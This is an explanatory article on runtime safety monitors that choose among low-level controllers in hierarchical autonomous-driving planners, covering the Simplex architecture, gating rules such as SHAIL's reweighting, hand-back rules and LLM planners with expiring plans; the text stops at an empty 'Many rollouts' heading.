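# Runtime safety monitors that choose between controllers in hierarchical autonomous planning

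## Planners, controllers and runtime monitors

A runtime safety monitor determines, while an autonomous vehicle or robot is operating, whether a given controller may take or keep control. In a hierarchical system, a high-level planner picks a manoeuvre, and one of several low-level controllers turns it into steering, braking or motor commands. Engineers of self-driving cars often divide the work this way because they can design and test a controller for one narrow task far more thoroughly than a single program that does everything. However, a controller that works well in the situations its designers had in mind may be dangerous in the situation where the planner starts it.

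A car approaching a roundabout might have a planner that chooses between three manoeuvres: accelerate, hold speed and brake hard. The planner receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, picks "accelerate", and passes control to a low-level controller, which adjusts the throttle many times a second until the manoeuvre ends. Then the planner picks again. *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated roundabout driver that works roughly this way, with a planner that learns from recorded human driving and a safety check on its choices.

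### Options

The standard formal description of a manoeuvre like "accelerate" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the term "option" for a course of action that lasts some time. An option o consists of an initiation set I_o, which contains the states in which the option may start; a control policy π_o, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state; and a termination probability β_o(s), which is the chance that the option stops when the system arrives in state s. If the policy is a conventional controller, it picks one action in each state with certainty.

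The planner may start option o only if the current state lies in I_o. The policy π_o then selects an action, the world moves to a new state s, and the option either stops, with probability β_o(s), or selects another action. When it stops, the planner chooses among all the options whose initiation sets contain the current state. For "accelerate", β_o might be 0 until the car reaches its target speed and 1 from then on. An option that runs for a fixed three seconds needs a small extension, which Sutton and colleagues also allow, because its stopping rule depends on the time since it started as well as on the current state.

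Sutton and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The initiation set contains the states in which the charger is in sight, and the termination probability is 1 if the robot loses sight of the charger or has docked. The designer therefore has to write a docking controller only for states where docking makes sense. Sutton and colleagues find it natural to assume that an option may continue only in states where it could also have started. This condition is hard to meet in traffic. Another car may enter the roundabout half a second after the vehicle starts accelerating, leaving the option running in a state where a sensible planner would not have started it.

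A planner that chose individual throttle commands could correct a bad one almost at once, but a planner that chooses options gives up control until the option ends. By then the car may already be in the path of another vehicle, so the planner needs information about which options are safe to start now. In principle the initiation sets carry this information, but a designer would have to write down in advance every combination of distances and speeds in which accelerating is acceptable. Jamgochian and colleagues explain that many common methods for training a planner also require the same choices in every state, so every option becomes formally available everywhere, including "accelerate" at a red light.

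A separate safety predictor estimates whether running each controller from the current state will stay safe. A gate uses these estimates to permit a controller, refuse it or change its chance of being selected. The predictor and gate together make up the runtime monitor. If a prediction worsens while an option is running, the monitor can also force a hand-back, which returns control to the planner before the option has finished.

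### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have used simple controllers to safeguard more advanced ones since at least the mid-1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) set out the Simplex architecture, which let operators upgrade the software of a running system even if the new software contained errors. The architecture began with feedback control and radar systems. The paper describes a factory whose research department had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager kept it out of the factory because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down.

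The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output, but copies share their design errors. Voting also produces what the 1995 report calls the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, while upgrading the majority lets a bug in the new version take the system down. Simplex replaces the copies with controllers that may behave quite differently, so long as each meets the same basic requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to the oxygen mask on an airliner, which is much inferior to a pressurised cabin but delivers enough oxygen to keep the passengers alive.

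In its basic form, the architecture has three components. The high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation. It can be as complicated as its designers like, and can even be a neural network, because the system's safety does not depend on proving that this controller behaves well. The high-assurance controller is the fallback, with a simple, well-understood design that gives up performance for stability. In slides on Lui Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo adds that this controller should also use a stripped-down operating system and well-established hardware, with requirements limited to critical functions. The decision module chooses between the two controllers. It leaves the high-performance controller in charge as long as the high-assurance controller could still take over successfully, and switches before that stops being true.

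*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on this family of designs, divides the decision module further into a part that predicts violations of the safety limits and a part that determines which controller's commands reach the machine. These correspond to the safety predictor and the gate. In the roundabout car, "accelerate" would serve as the high-performance controller and "brake hard" as the high-assurance controller. The main difference is that a Simplex decision module assesses one controller that is already running, whereas a monitor in a hierarchical system assesses several controllers before any of them starts.

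In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha argues for the design using the example of a program that sorts lists, where correctness is critical and speed is only desirable. Suppose that engineers can prove the correctness of BubbleSort, a slow elementary method, but cannot verify a faster program, ComplexFastSort. Sha puts the two programs in separate virtual machines and lets ComplexFastSort access the list only through a small verified object, "permute". This object allows the program to rearrange items but not to change, add or delete any, since otherwise a faulty program could return an empty list, which is trivially in order. When ComplexFastSort finishes, permute checks the order in one pass. A timer, set according to the program's expected speed, runs in the meantime. If ComplexFastSort is late or the order is wrong, BubbleSort sorts the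 list.

The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that the proof would hold even if a human did the sorting. The loss of performance is also limited, because the worst case is a wasted wait followed by a BubbleSort. Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity", meaning that the simple part limits the harm the complex part's mistakes can do, without making the complex part any better.

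Sha argues that having several different programs vote helps less than having one simple component that reliably performs the critical function. Foo's slides reproduce Sha's rough model, in which the reliability of a program over time t is R(t) = e^(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E the development effort and k a constant. Reliability falls with complexity and rises with effort, which is finite. With kCt = 1 and E = 10, a single program works with probability e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. If three teams split the same effort, each program works with probability e^(−0.3), or about 0.741. A majority of the three is then right with probability 3(0.741)² − 2(0.741)³, or about 0.833, which is worse than the single program even on the generous assumption that the three fail independently. The model is crude and the numbers are only illustrative, but Sha's conclusion does not depend on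 their exact values.

Control commands are harder to check than the output in the sorting example, because a list can wait in memory until the check is complete, whereas a braking or steering command acts on the vehicle at once. Sha accepts that for many physical systems nobody can determine whether a complex controller's command is correct. He instead uses a weaker test, which is whether the simple controller could still handle the state that follows the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller can't handle, and allows the rest even though they may be incorrect. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can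 stabilise.

### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

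The same thing happens at lower speeds. Suppose the car approaches the roundabout at 10 metres per second and "brake hard" slows it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. Thirty metres before the give-way line, the car is in the recoverable region for stopping at the line. At 8 metres it is outside that region, although it has not broken a rule and will not for most of another second. A monitor that waited for the violation would always act too late, so it has to switch to the fallback while the car is still in the recoverable region.

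The region is specific to one fallback on one machine. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the existence, size and shape of a safe set depend on the controller. The region also grows with better brakes and shrinks on a wet road. In traffic, it depends on other people too. Stopping short of the line is usually harmless, but stopping with the front of the car across the circulating lane may cause the collision that the fallback should prevent. Working out where the boundary lies and when to give control back after a switch are both substantial problems.

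### An external prediction

A monitor is external if its prediction does not come from the controller it monitors, so a neural network's own confidence score does not qualify. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that small malicious changes to a network's input can make it produce a wrong output with very high confidence. In their design, the neural controller runs under Linux in one virtual machine, while the safety monitor and the fallback run in another. A hypervisor (a thin layer of software that divides one computer among several systems) keeps the two apart, so a fault or an intrusion on the Linux side should leave the monitor intact.

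According to Hobbs and colleagues, this separation also means that the safety mechanism does not become harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again each time they change that controller. This is much of the attraction for a developer who retrains a network every few weeks.

An external monitor can still use information from the controller. Nesti and colleagues allow theirs to read the network's output, or even its internal activations. An external monitor can also make the same mistakes as the controller. For example, if both rely on one camera and it misses a cyclist, both can be wrong.

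### Success, safety and rescue

Calling a controller "safe" can mean any of three predictions. The first is that the controller will succeed, which for the roundabout means that the car enters, goes round and leaves at its exit. The second is that the controller will stay safe while it runs, whether or not it reaches its goal. The third is that the fallback can still rescue the system if the controller goes wrong.

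In ordinary driving, one of these can hold without the others. A car that waits forever at the give-way line may be perfectly safe, with its fallback always available, but it never completes the manoeuvre. A car that accelerates into a long enough gap succeeds and stays safe, but there may be a second partway through when braking hard would leave it in the path of the vehicle behind. During that second no fallback is available, so the car's safety depends on the prediction that the manoeuvre will work. Conversely, a controller may be one that would drive straight through the give-way line if left alone, but thirty metres before the line the fallback can still stop the car, so a Simplex monitor could reasonably let the controller continue a little longer.

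Published systems differ in which of these they predict or measure. In 1995, Sha and colleagues separated safety specifications, which rule out states involving damage or injury, from performance specifications such as response time. Jamgochian and colleagues report a "success rate", which is the share of simulated drives that do not end in a collision, so it measures safety. They measure progress separately, by distance travelled. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a method that needs no backup controller and learns the probability that an option will execute safely. A planner can use that probability to avoid a dangerous option, but it is not evidence that the system could recover once the option has begun to fail.

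### Missed failures and false alarms

The monitor can miss a failure by classifying a controller as safe when it is not, or raise a false alarm by classifying a controller as unsafe when it would have been safe. If the null hypothesis is that no collision is coming, a false alarm is a Type I error and a missed failure is a Type II error.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter suggests that a monitor's unnecessary interventions matter, as well as the missed failures that end in a crash. The system takes over from the human pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues recount how in May 2016 it saved a student who had lost consciousness in a turn and was diving towards the Arizona desert. They also report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system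 off, and so lose its protection. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". A lift door needs the opposite balance, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening for nobody.

In the roundabout car, false alarms take options away from the planner. If there are enough of them, only "brake hard" is left, and the car stops where other drivers do not expect it. False alarms are also harder to count than missed failures. A missed failure may cause a crash, but when the monitor blocks an option, nobody sees what would have happened if it had run. To find out, developers need a simulation or a trial in which the monitor records its decisions without enforcing them.

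Engineers often call a design with a monitor and a fallback "fail-safe", but the term describes the design's purpose, and someone still has to show that it works. Sha lists three properties that need verification under a stated set of possible faults: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software; the simple controller must run within its time limits; and it must function correctly despite every fault in the set. A fallback can fail the third requirement even when it works exactly as designed. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose inertial navigation system has failed. An automatic recovery that acted on the false attitude reading could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Similarly, calling "brake hard" the safe option does not show that it is safe on ice or with a lorry close behind.

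## How predicted safety changes which controller is selected

A monitor that estimates the safety of every option also needs a rule for using the estimates. SHAIL makes an option less likely to run as its predicted safety falls, rather than forbidding dangerous options outright.

SHAIL stands for Safety-Aware Hierarchical Adversarial Imitation Learning. Jamgochian and colleagues train a planner on recordings of human driving, which show how each car moved but not which manoeuvre its driver intended. They therefore train a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded driving from simulated driving. The planner's reward for an option is the discriminator's score for how human the resulting driving is, summed over the time the option runs. This reward has no separate collision penalty, so the planner learns to be only as cautious as the recorded drivers were, and any further caution has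 to come from the gate.

### Selection in SHAIL

SHAIL's planner contains a learned selector, a neural network written ψ, which gives each option o a preference ψ(o|s) in the current state s. The preferences add up to 1, and without a gate the planner would pick each option with that probability. The safety predictor separately gives each option a number p_safe(s,o) between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the option is safe if it runs from s. The gate multiplies the two numbers for each option, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

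π(o|s) = p_safe(s,o) ψ(o|s) / Σ_o′ p_safe(s,o′) ψ(o′|s)

The planner draws one option at random with these probabilities.

Suppose the selector in the roundabout car assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "accelerate", 0.3 to "hold speed" and 0.1 to "brake hard", and the predictor gives them safety values of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. Multiplying each probability by its safety value gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.10, which total 0.49. Dividing each product by this total lowers the chance of "accelerate" from 60% to 24%, and raises "hold speed" from 30% to 55% and "brake hard" from 10% to 20%.

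The formula applies Bayes' rule. If the selector chose many times from the same state and someone discarded every choice that turned out to be unsafe, the remaining choices would have the distribution π. A car on the road cannot discard a choice after making it, so drawing from π does not ensure that the next choice will be safe.

The rule is also undefined if every option has a predicted safety of exactly 0, because all the products are then 0 and the rule divides by their total. Jamgochian and colleagues therefore require at least one option with nonzero predicted safety, such as a permanent safe controller. This requirement keeps the division valid, but it doesn't ensure that the selected option is likely to be safe. If one option scores 0.001 and the others score 0, the planner always picks the first, even though its predicted chance of being safe is one in a thousand.

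### Training with the gate in place

The gate has to be part of the training as well. SHAIL improves its selector with policy gradients, a family of methods that run the current planner and make the choices that earned more reward more likely in future. The calculation uses the probability with which the planner made each choice, and with a gate in place that probability is π, not ψ. Taking the logarithm of the selection rule gives

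log π(o|s) = log p_safe(s,o) + log ψ(o|s) − log Σ_o′ p_safe(s,o′) ψ(o′|s)

The term log p_safe(s,o) does not depend on the selector's weights, so it does not affect the training step. The sum does depend on them, and it contains the predicted safety of every option, including those the planner did not pick. Each record in SHAIL's training memory therefore holds the state, the chosen option, the reward and the safety values of all the options when the choice was made.

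In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) apply the same selection rule to single actions, such as braking or steering left. They criticise older designs in which a shield (their word for a gate) rejects unsafe actions, but training updates the planner as if it had chosen the permitted actions without the shield. The planner can then settle on an inferior policy even when the shield's safety information is perfect. Training on the reweighted probabilities removes this mismatch.

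Yang and colleagues point out that a selector trained with a gate will generally differ from one trained without it. If the gate has always given "accelerate" a score of 0 at a red light, nothing in training has pushed the selector toward a low preference for accelerating there. Removing the gate after training may therefore expose preferences that nobody has tested.

### Four gates compared

Reweighting can leave a risky option as the most likely choice. Suppose the selector assigns probability 0.9 to "accelerate" and 0.1 to "hold speed", and their predicted safety is 0.5 and 1.0. Multiplying each probability by its predicted safety gives 0.45 and 0.10, so the planner still accelerates with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. The overall predicted chance of a safe choice rises only from 55% to 59%.

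Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers the predicted safety of the planner's choice in any state. Under the original preferences, the predicted safety of the choice is the average of p_safe. After reweighting, it is the average of p_safe² divided by the average of p_safe. This is at least as large as the original average, because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. The proof does not give the size of the improvement, which is four percentage points in this example.

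Reweighting multiplies the odds between two options by the ratio of their safety values. Here the selector's odds of 9 to 1 in favour of accelerating become 4.5 to 1. To bring the chance of "accelerate" below 1%, its predicted safety would have to be about 0.001. Reweighting also has little effect among options that all look fairly safe. An option with a predicted safety of 0.99 is ten times as likely to fail as one with 0.999, but reweighting shifts the odds between them by less than 1%. Nobody would accept a manoeuvre that fails half the time, so a road vehicle needs to distinguish between small risks like these.

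Reweighting depends only on relative safety, so it does not respond when every option is dangerous. If two options have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and both score 0.1 for safety, the products are 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their total gives back 0.9 and 0.1. The planner behaves exactly as it would if both options had scored 1.0. The total, here 0.1, reflects the absolute risk, but the division removes that information. Yang and colleagues bring it back during training with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the planner's predicted safety, and report that reweighting and the penalty work poorly without each other. The penalty can teach a planner to avoid states where every option is dangerous, but it does not change what the gate does once a car is in one. To handle that case, the monitor could compare the total with a fixed limit and call the fallback controller when the total is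 too low.

A graded rule still has advantages. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a car's sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. A gate that can only allow or block an action discards this uncertainty. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that shields which block actions outright limit exploration, whereas reweighting occasionally lets unsafe actions through. This is a good argument for reweighting in a training simulator, where a collision does little harm and the planner can learn from it, but a poor one in a car carrying passengers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* uses the same reweighting rule for whole options.

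Excluding options below a threshold is stricter than reweighting them. With a threshold of 0.9, "accelerate" is never available in the example, so the planner always holds its speed. If both options score 0.1, neither is available and the fallback controller takes over. The drawback is that an option scoring 0.91 keeps its full preference while one scoring 0.89 is excluded. The gate's behaviour therefore depends on the threshold, and choosing a good one is a separate problem. A designer can also combine exclusion with reweighting by setting every score below the threshold to 0 before multiplying.

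*Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways* (Mirchevska, Hügle and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that chooses a gap between two cars on a motorway. Before each choice, a conventional trajectory planner looks for collision-free paths to the surrounding gaps within six seconds, and only gaps that at least one path can reach become options. The neural network uses each gap's position, speed and length to evaluate it separately, so it can handle any number of gaps. SHAIL cannot remove options because its training method needs a fixed set, but giving an option a score of 0 has the same effect.

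A gate could also bypass the selector and take the option with the lowest predicted risk. In the example, this picks "hold speed" every time. The planner's preferences would no longer count, so a car at a busy roundabout would tend to wait as long as waiting scored slightly better than entering. Tiny differences between predictions, which may just be error, would decide the manoeuvre. The rule makes more sense when exclusion has removed every option, because the planner then has to pick the least bad one anyway.

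The remaining method is to let the planner choose, then veto the choice if it looks unsafe. If the planner then draws again until the gate accepts an option, the result is the same as exclusion but slower, taking ten draws on average when the acceptable options have a combined preference of 0.1. If the monitor replaces each vetoed choice with the fallback, the car in the example runs the fallback 90% of the time and holds its speed only 10% of the time, even though holding speed was safe throughout. The advantage of using the fallback this way is that the monitor assesses only one option per decision, as in Simplex.

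| Gate | Chance of "accelerate" | Chance of "hold speed" | Result if both score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | Preferences stay at 90% and 10% |
| Reweighting | 82% | 18% | Preferences stay at 90% and 10% |
| Exclusion below 0.9 | 0% | 100% | The fallback runs |
| Lowest predicted risk | 0% | 100% | A tie, so either option may run |
| Veto below 0.9, replaced by the fallback | 0% | 10%, with the fallback at 90% | The fallback runs |

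### Hand-back while an option is running

To decide when to hand back control, Jamgochian and colleagues repeat the prediction at every time step and set the option's termination probability to

β_o(s) = 1 − p_safe(s,o)

The option continues if the predicted safety is 1 and stops if it is 0, in which case the planner chooses again. For values in between, whether the option continues or stops is random.

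Under this rule, even a small chance of interruption at each step adds up over the length of an option. If an option lasts 50 steps (five seconds at ten steps per second) and its predicted safety stays at 0.99, it finishes with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the monitor interrupts it 39% of the time. At 0.9 per step, it would finish less than 1% of the time. Checking more often also increases interruptions. With predicted safety at 0.99 and twenty checks per second, the option would face 100 checks in the same five seconds and finish only 37% of the time, although the traffic would be no more dangerous.

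The selection rule and the hand-back rule treat p_safe as two different probabilities. In the selection rule, it is the probability that the whole manoeuvre is safe when the option runs from the current state. In the hand-back rule, it is used as the probability of continuing for one more step. If a 50-step manoeuvre has a 99% chance of staying safe and the risk is spread evenly, the matching probability for a single step is the fiftieth root of 0.99, or about 0.9998. The score for a whole option therefore cannot serve as a per-step stopping rule. The monitor could first convert the score to a per-step probability, or it could hand back control when the score for the rest of the option falls below a limit. With a limit, an option whose score stays above it can run to the end however often the monitor checks.

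The rule can also be too slow to stop a dangerous option, particularly when combined with reweighting. Handing back control helps only if the gate then steers the planner towards a different option. In the earlier example, "accelerate" has a preference of 0.9 and a predicted safety of 0.5. If the scores stay the same from one step to the next, the option continues half the time. Otherwise it hands back control, and the planner selects it again with probability 0.82, so the car is still accelerating at the next step about 91% of the time.

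Under the formula as written, an option with a predicted safety of 1 would also never end, because its termination probability would always be 0. A practical system needs a second condition to detect when the manoeuvre is complete, such as reaching the target time.

Jamgochian and colleagues present their rule as an extension of the one used by Mirchevska and colleagues, which treats a gap as either available or unavailable. Once a second, the motorway system checks whether the car has reached its chosen gap and whether the gap is still available. If the gap has closed, the planner picks another that the car can reach. Otherwise, the car keeps going. The reward includes a small penalty for changing gaps, to discourage repeated switching. At its target speed of 30 metres per second, the simulated car travels 30 metres between checks. The check assumes that the surrounding cars hold a constant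 speed.

Mirchevska and colleagues trained the planner on about 150 hours of simulated driving and tested it in 80 random scenarios with between 10 and 80 surrounding vehicles. They measured average speed and, in two harder scenarios, also how long the drive took. In one of these, the car had to brake and move into a slower gap behind it to get out of a blocked lane, and only the planner that chose between gaps learned to do so. A comparison planner, whose lane changes always took three seconds, often had no feasible lane change. These results show that a planner restricted to reachable gaps can still make good long-term choices, but the published comparison does not report collisions, so it provides no evidence about them.

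In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) check safety more often, at every time step. Their motorway options include changing speed in steps of 2 metres per second and changing lane over about five seconds. The system tests whether the car could still brake in time if it were already at the option's target speed and position. An option that fails the test cannot start, and one that fails partway through stops immediately. An emergency option, which slows the car as fast as the safety limits allow, is always available. It lasts only one step, so the planner can switch to a better option as soon as there is one.

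An interrupted lane change leaves the car between lanes, so the planner needs an option that can start from there. De Cooman and Suykens define a lane change as a move to the nearest lane centre on one side. A car that has abandoned a move to the left can therefore use the "change right" option to return to the middle of its original lane.

None of De Cooman and Suykens's trained planners crashed in the simulator, in training or in testing. This is hard to attribute to the gate, because they also limit the speed and position commands to a safe range whichever option is running, and a comparison planner with these limits but no options did not crash either. The other cars all followed fixed rules.

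### SHAIL in the roundabout

Jamgochian and colleagues tested SHAIL on the INTERACTION dataset, a collection of recorded traffic from roundabouts and junctions. They used a roundabout in the United States with five recordings and more than 750 vehicle tracks. In each simulated drive, the planner controls only the acceleration of one car, which stays on its recorded path. The planner receives the car's speed and rate of turn, and the relative position and speed of the nearest vehicle in each of five surrounding sectors. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements, but the simulator lets a vehicle adjust its speed if it is about to cause a collision that would not be the test car's fault.

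Each option consists of a target speed and a target time, and the low-level controller holds the constant acceleration that reaches that speed at that time. The safety predictor checks whether the option would lead to a collision if every other vehicle kept its current velocity, and returns 1 or 0. Jamgochian and colleagues override this check for HardBrake, the option with the strongest braking, and always count it as valid. This ensures that there is always an option to select, even if braking hard is unsafe.

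With a predictor that returns only 0 or 1, reweighting is identical to exclusion, because an option that fails the check has no chance of selection and the rest keep their relative preferences. The hand-back rule also becomes deterministic, since an option continues while the predictor forecasts safety and stops otherwise. The experiment therefore avoids the weaknesses described above, but it provides no evidence of how SHAIL would perform with graded probabilities, which are the main novelty of its selection rule.

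Jamgochian and colleagues compared SHAIL with four alternatives. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a fixed formula for following the car in front. Behaviour cloning copies the human acceleration in each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a discriminator, as SHAIL does, but its network sets the acceleration directly, without options. HAIL is SHAIL without the safety layer or early termination. They trained each learned model five times. In one experiment they trained and tested on the same recording, and in the other they trained on four recordings and tested on the fifth.

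| Model | Drives without a collision, same recording | Drives without a collision, held-out recording |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.2% | 56.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 45.3% ± 3.0 | 40.4% ± 3.1 |
| GAIL | 68.3% ± 4.8 | 51.6% ± 6.8 |
| HAIL | 53.0% ± 24.1 | 39.9% ± 8.6 |
| SHAIL | 77.7% ± 3.1 | 64.4% ± 6.8 |

The ranges are two standard deviations across the five training runs. SHAIL had the highest success rate in both experiments. On the same recording, its cars travelled 70.6 metres on average, compared with 54.5 for HAIL and 82.1 for the human drivers, so they did not succeed by standing still. Its accelerations were much less like those of human drivers than GAIL's were, which Jamgochian and colleagues attribute to options that hold a fixed acceleration and make the ride jerky.

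The SHAIL paper concludes that the safety layer makes it possible to "guarantee that only safe and feasible actions are executed". However, 22.3% of SHAIL's drives ended in a collision on the recording it had trained on, and 35.6% did on the held-out one. The guarantee is only that the planner never starts an option, other than HardBrake, that the predictor expects to collide. The predictor can be wrong whenever another driver speeds up or slows down, as drivers at a roundabout do constantly, and a better forecast would avoid some of these errors. HardBrake may also run when the predictor would have rejected it. The published success rate combines both kinds of failure, so it does not show which was more common.

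The comparison with HAIL suggests a large benefit, of 24.7 percentage points on the same recording and 24.5 on the held-out one. But HAIL lacks both the check before an option starts and the hand-back while it runs, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Testing two more versions, one with only the check and one with only the hand-back, would have separated their effects. Jamgochian and colleagues stress that HAIL cannot stop an option that has become unsafe, and note that their controllers make this worse because they never adjust their plan to the traffic. Hand-back may therefore account for much of the benefit.

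HAIL is also a weak baseline. It did worse than GAIL in both experiments, so committing to fixed accelerations without any protection caused collisions that a planner without options would have avoided. Part of SHAIL's gain over HAIL comes from preventing these collisions. SHAIL's gain over GAIL, 9.4 points on the same recording and 12.8 on the held-out one, is probably the fairer measure of what options and a monitor add together.

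In the held-out test, SHAIL's lead in success rate grows only over GAIL, although Jamgochian and colleagues write that its advantage over the other models is even greater there. The lead shrinks from 11.5 points to 8.1 over IDM and from 32.4 to 24.0 over behaviour cloning, and barely changes over HAIL. The test is encouraging but narrow because the held-out recording comes from the same roundabout, as the researchers acknowledge, so it shows how SHAIL performs with new vehicles in a familiar place.

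### Plans that expire

SHAIL's planner can choose again as soon as it gets control back. A large language model running in a data centre may take several seconds to answer, and by then the traffic has changed. *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) therefore asks the model for a plan early and checks at every step whether the plan is still valid.

Their system generates possible short-term futures for a car on a simulated motorway. Some follow from the car's own actions, some assume that a nearby vehicle does something awkward, such as braking sharply, and others add a hazard, such as a blocked lane. The language model picks one, and the system stores it as a "strategic forecast", which contains an action, a time limit, a fallback action, conditions that must stay true and conditions that cancel the plan. For example, a plan might require a gap of at least 12 metres to the car in front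 and be cancelled if the time to collision falls below 2 seconds.

A faster supervisor then checks the plan once per simulated second. The plan becomes invalid if its time limit has passed, a required condition is false, a cancelling condition is true, or a "drift score" exceeds a limit. The drift score measures how far the situation has departed from the plan's assumptions. It rises when the gap ahead or the time to collision is shorter than expected, or when the car is in the wrong lane. Once the plan is invalid, the fallback action takes over within one step and the system requests a new plan from the language model.

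These conditions avoid one of the problems with SHAIL's hand-back rule. Checking more often whether the gap is at least 12 metres, for example, does not by itself make the plan more likely to end. The time limit also restricts how old a plan can get. However, the language model has to choose the right conditions in advance, and it can use only the gap ahead, the time to collision and the drift score. A plan therefore has no condition that refers directly to, for example, a car approaching quickly from behind.

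Qiu and Schotten measure delay as "effective lag", the time taken by the language model calls minus how long the plan remains usable. With GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, effective lag fell from 3.07 seconds with one-second plans to almost zero with four-second plans and −7.79 seconds with twelve-second plans. The calls took about four seconds in every case, so the lag fell because the plans lasted longer. But average speed also fell, from 73.4 kilometres per hour with one-second plans to 68.7 with four-second plans and 50.0 with twelve-second plans, which Qiu and Schotten interpret as stale plans leading to cautious driving.

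Qiu and Schotten tested 20 settings, varying the length of the plans, the drift limit and the available futures, and had no collisions in any of them. They ran each setting on ten randomly generated traffic scenes of 20 steps, and calculate that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. Language models that chose every action directly, without stored plans, also had no collisions on these scenes. For these reasons, Qiu and Schotten do not claim that their design is safer.

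They attribute the car's safety to the required and cancelling conditions, together with the fallback, because collisions stayed at zero even with the drift limit switched off. The evidence for this is thin, because no experiment switched off the conditions themselves and the scenes were easy enough that other designs also avoided collisions. In a version of the system that replayed stored plans without a second language model call, plans from Qwen3-235B led to a collision in one of the ten scenes, with the same conditions in force.

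## Predictions computed from a model of the system

The gates described so far take the predicted safety of each option as an input. One way to compute it is from a model, which consists of equations for how the vehicle moves and assumptions about what everyone else will do. The predictor starts from the perceived positions and speeds, which are assumed to be correct, and checks whether the option would lead to a collision. It can check a single future, a random sample of futures, or every future within stated limits.

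| Method | Inputs | Output | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Current positions and velocities | Collision or no collision | Another vehicle changes speed or direction |
| Rollouts | A simulator and a probability for each way other drivers may behave | Share of simulated runs that fail | The dangerous behaviour is rare or missing from the simulator |
| Reachable set | Equations of motion and limits on every uncertain quantity | Safe, or possibly unsafe | Reality exceeds the limits, or the limits are so wide that nearly everything looks unsafe |

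### A single extrapolation

The prediction that takes the least computing is to move every other vehicle forward at its present velocity and check for overlaps, as SHAIL's collision check does. A monitor can repeat this for every option at every time step. A related measure, time to collision, is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (Wang, Leung and Pavone, 2020) treats three seconds as the boundary between safe and unsafe, after the rule of thumb taught to drivers.

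Suppose two cars travel one behind the other at 10 metres per second, 8 metres apart. The gap is not closing, so the extrapolation predicts no collision over any time horizon. Then the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the rear car brakes equally hard one second later. The rear car needs 18.3 metres to stop, 10 metres before its brakes act and 10²/(2 × 6), or 8.3 metres, while braking. It has only 16.3 metres, the original gap plus the 8.3 metres the front car travels before stopping, so it hits the front car at about 4.9 metres per second.

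The first forecast was calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about the front car, so a more precise extrapolation would not have helped. Repeating the extrapolation does help, because the time to collision drops to three seconds about 0.42 seconds after the front car starts to brake. Since both cars brake equally hard, the rear car can still stop in time if it starts braking within 0.8 seconds of the front car, the time it takes to cover the 8-metre gap. A monitor that acts on the three-second limit therefore has a little under 0.4 seconds to apply the brakes.

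The predictor could instead use the worst case for the front car's behaviour. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving rules, defines its minimum gap this way. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole response time before braking. If the rear car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and takes one second to respond, it needs 23 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is 14.7 metres. This gap protects against the sudden stop, but it is nearly twice as long, and on a busy road other drivers are likely to move into it.

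### Many rollouts

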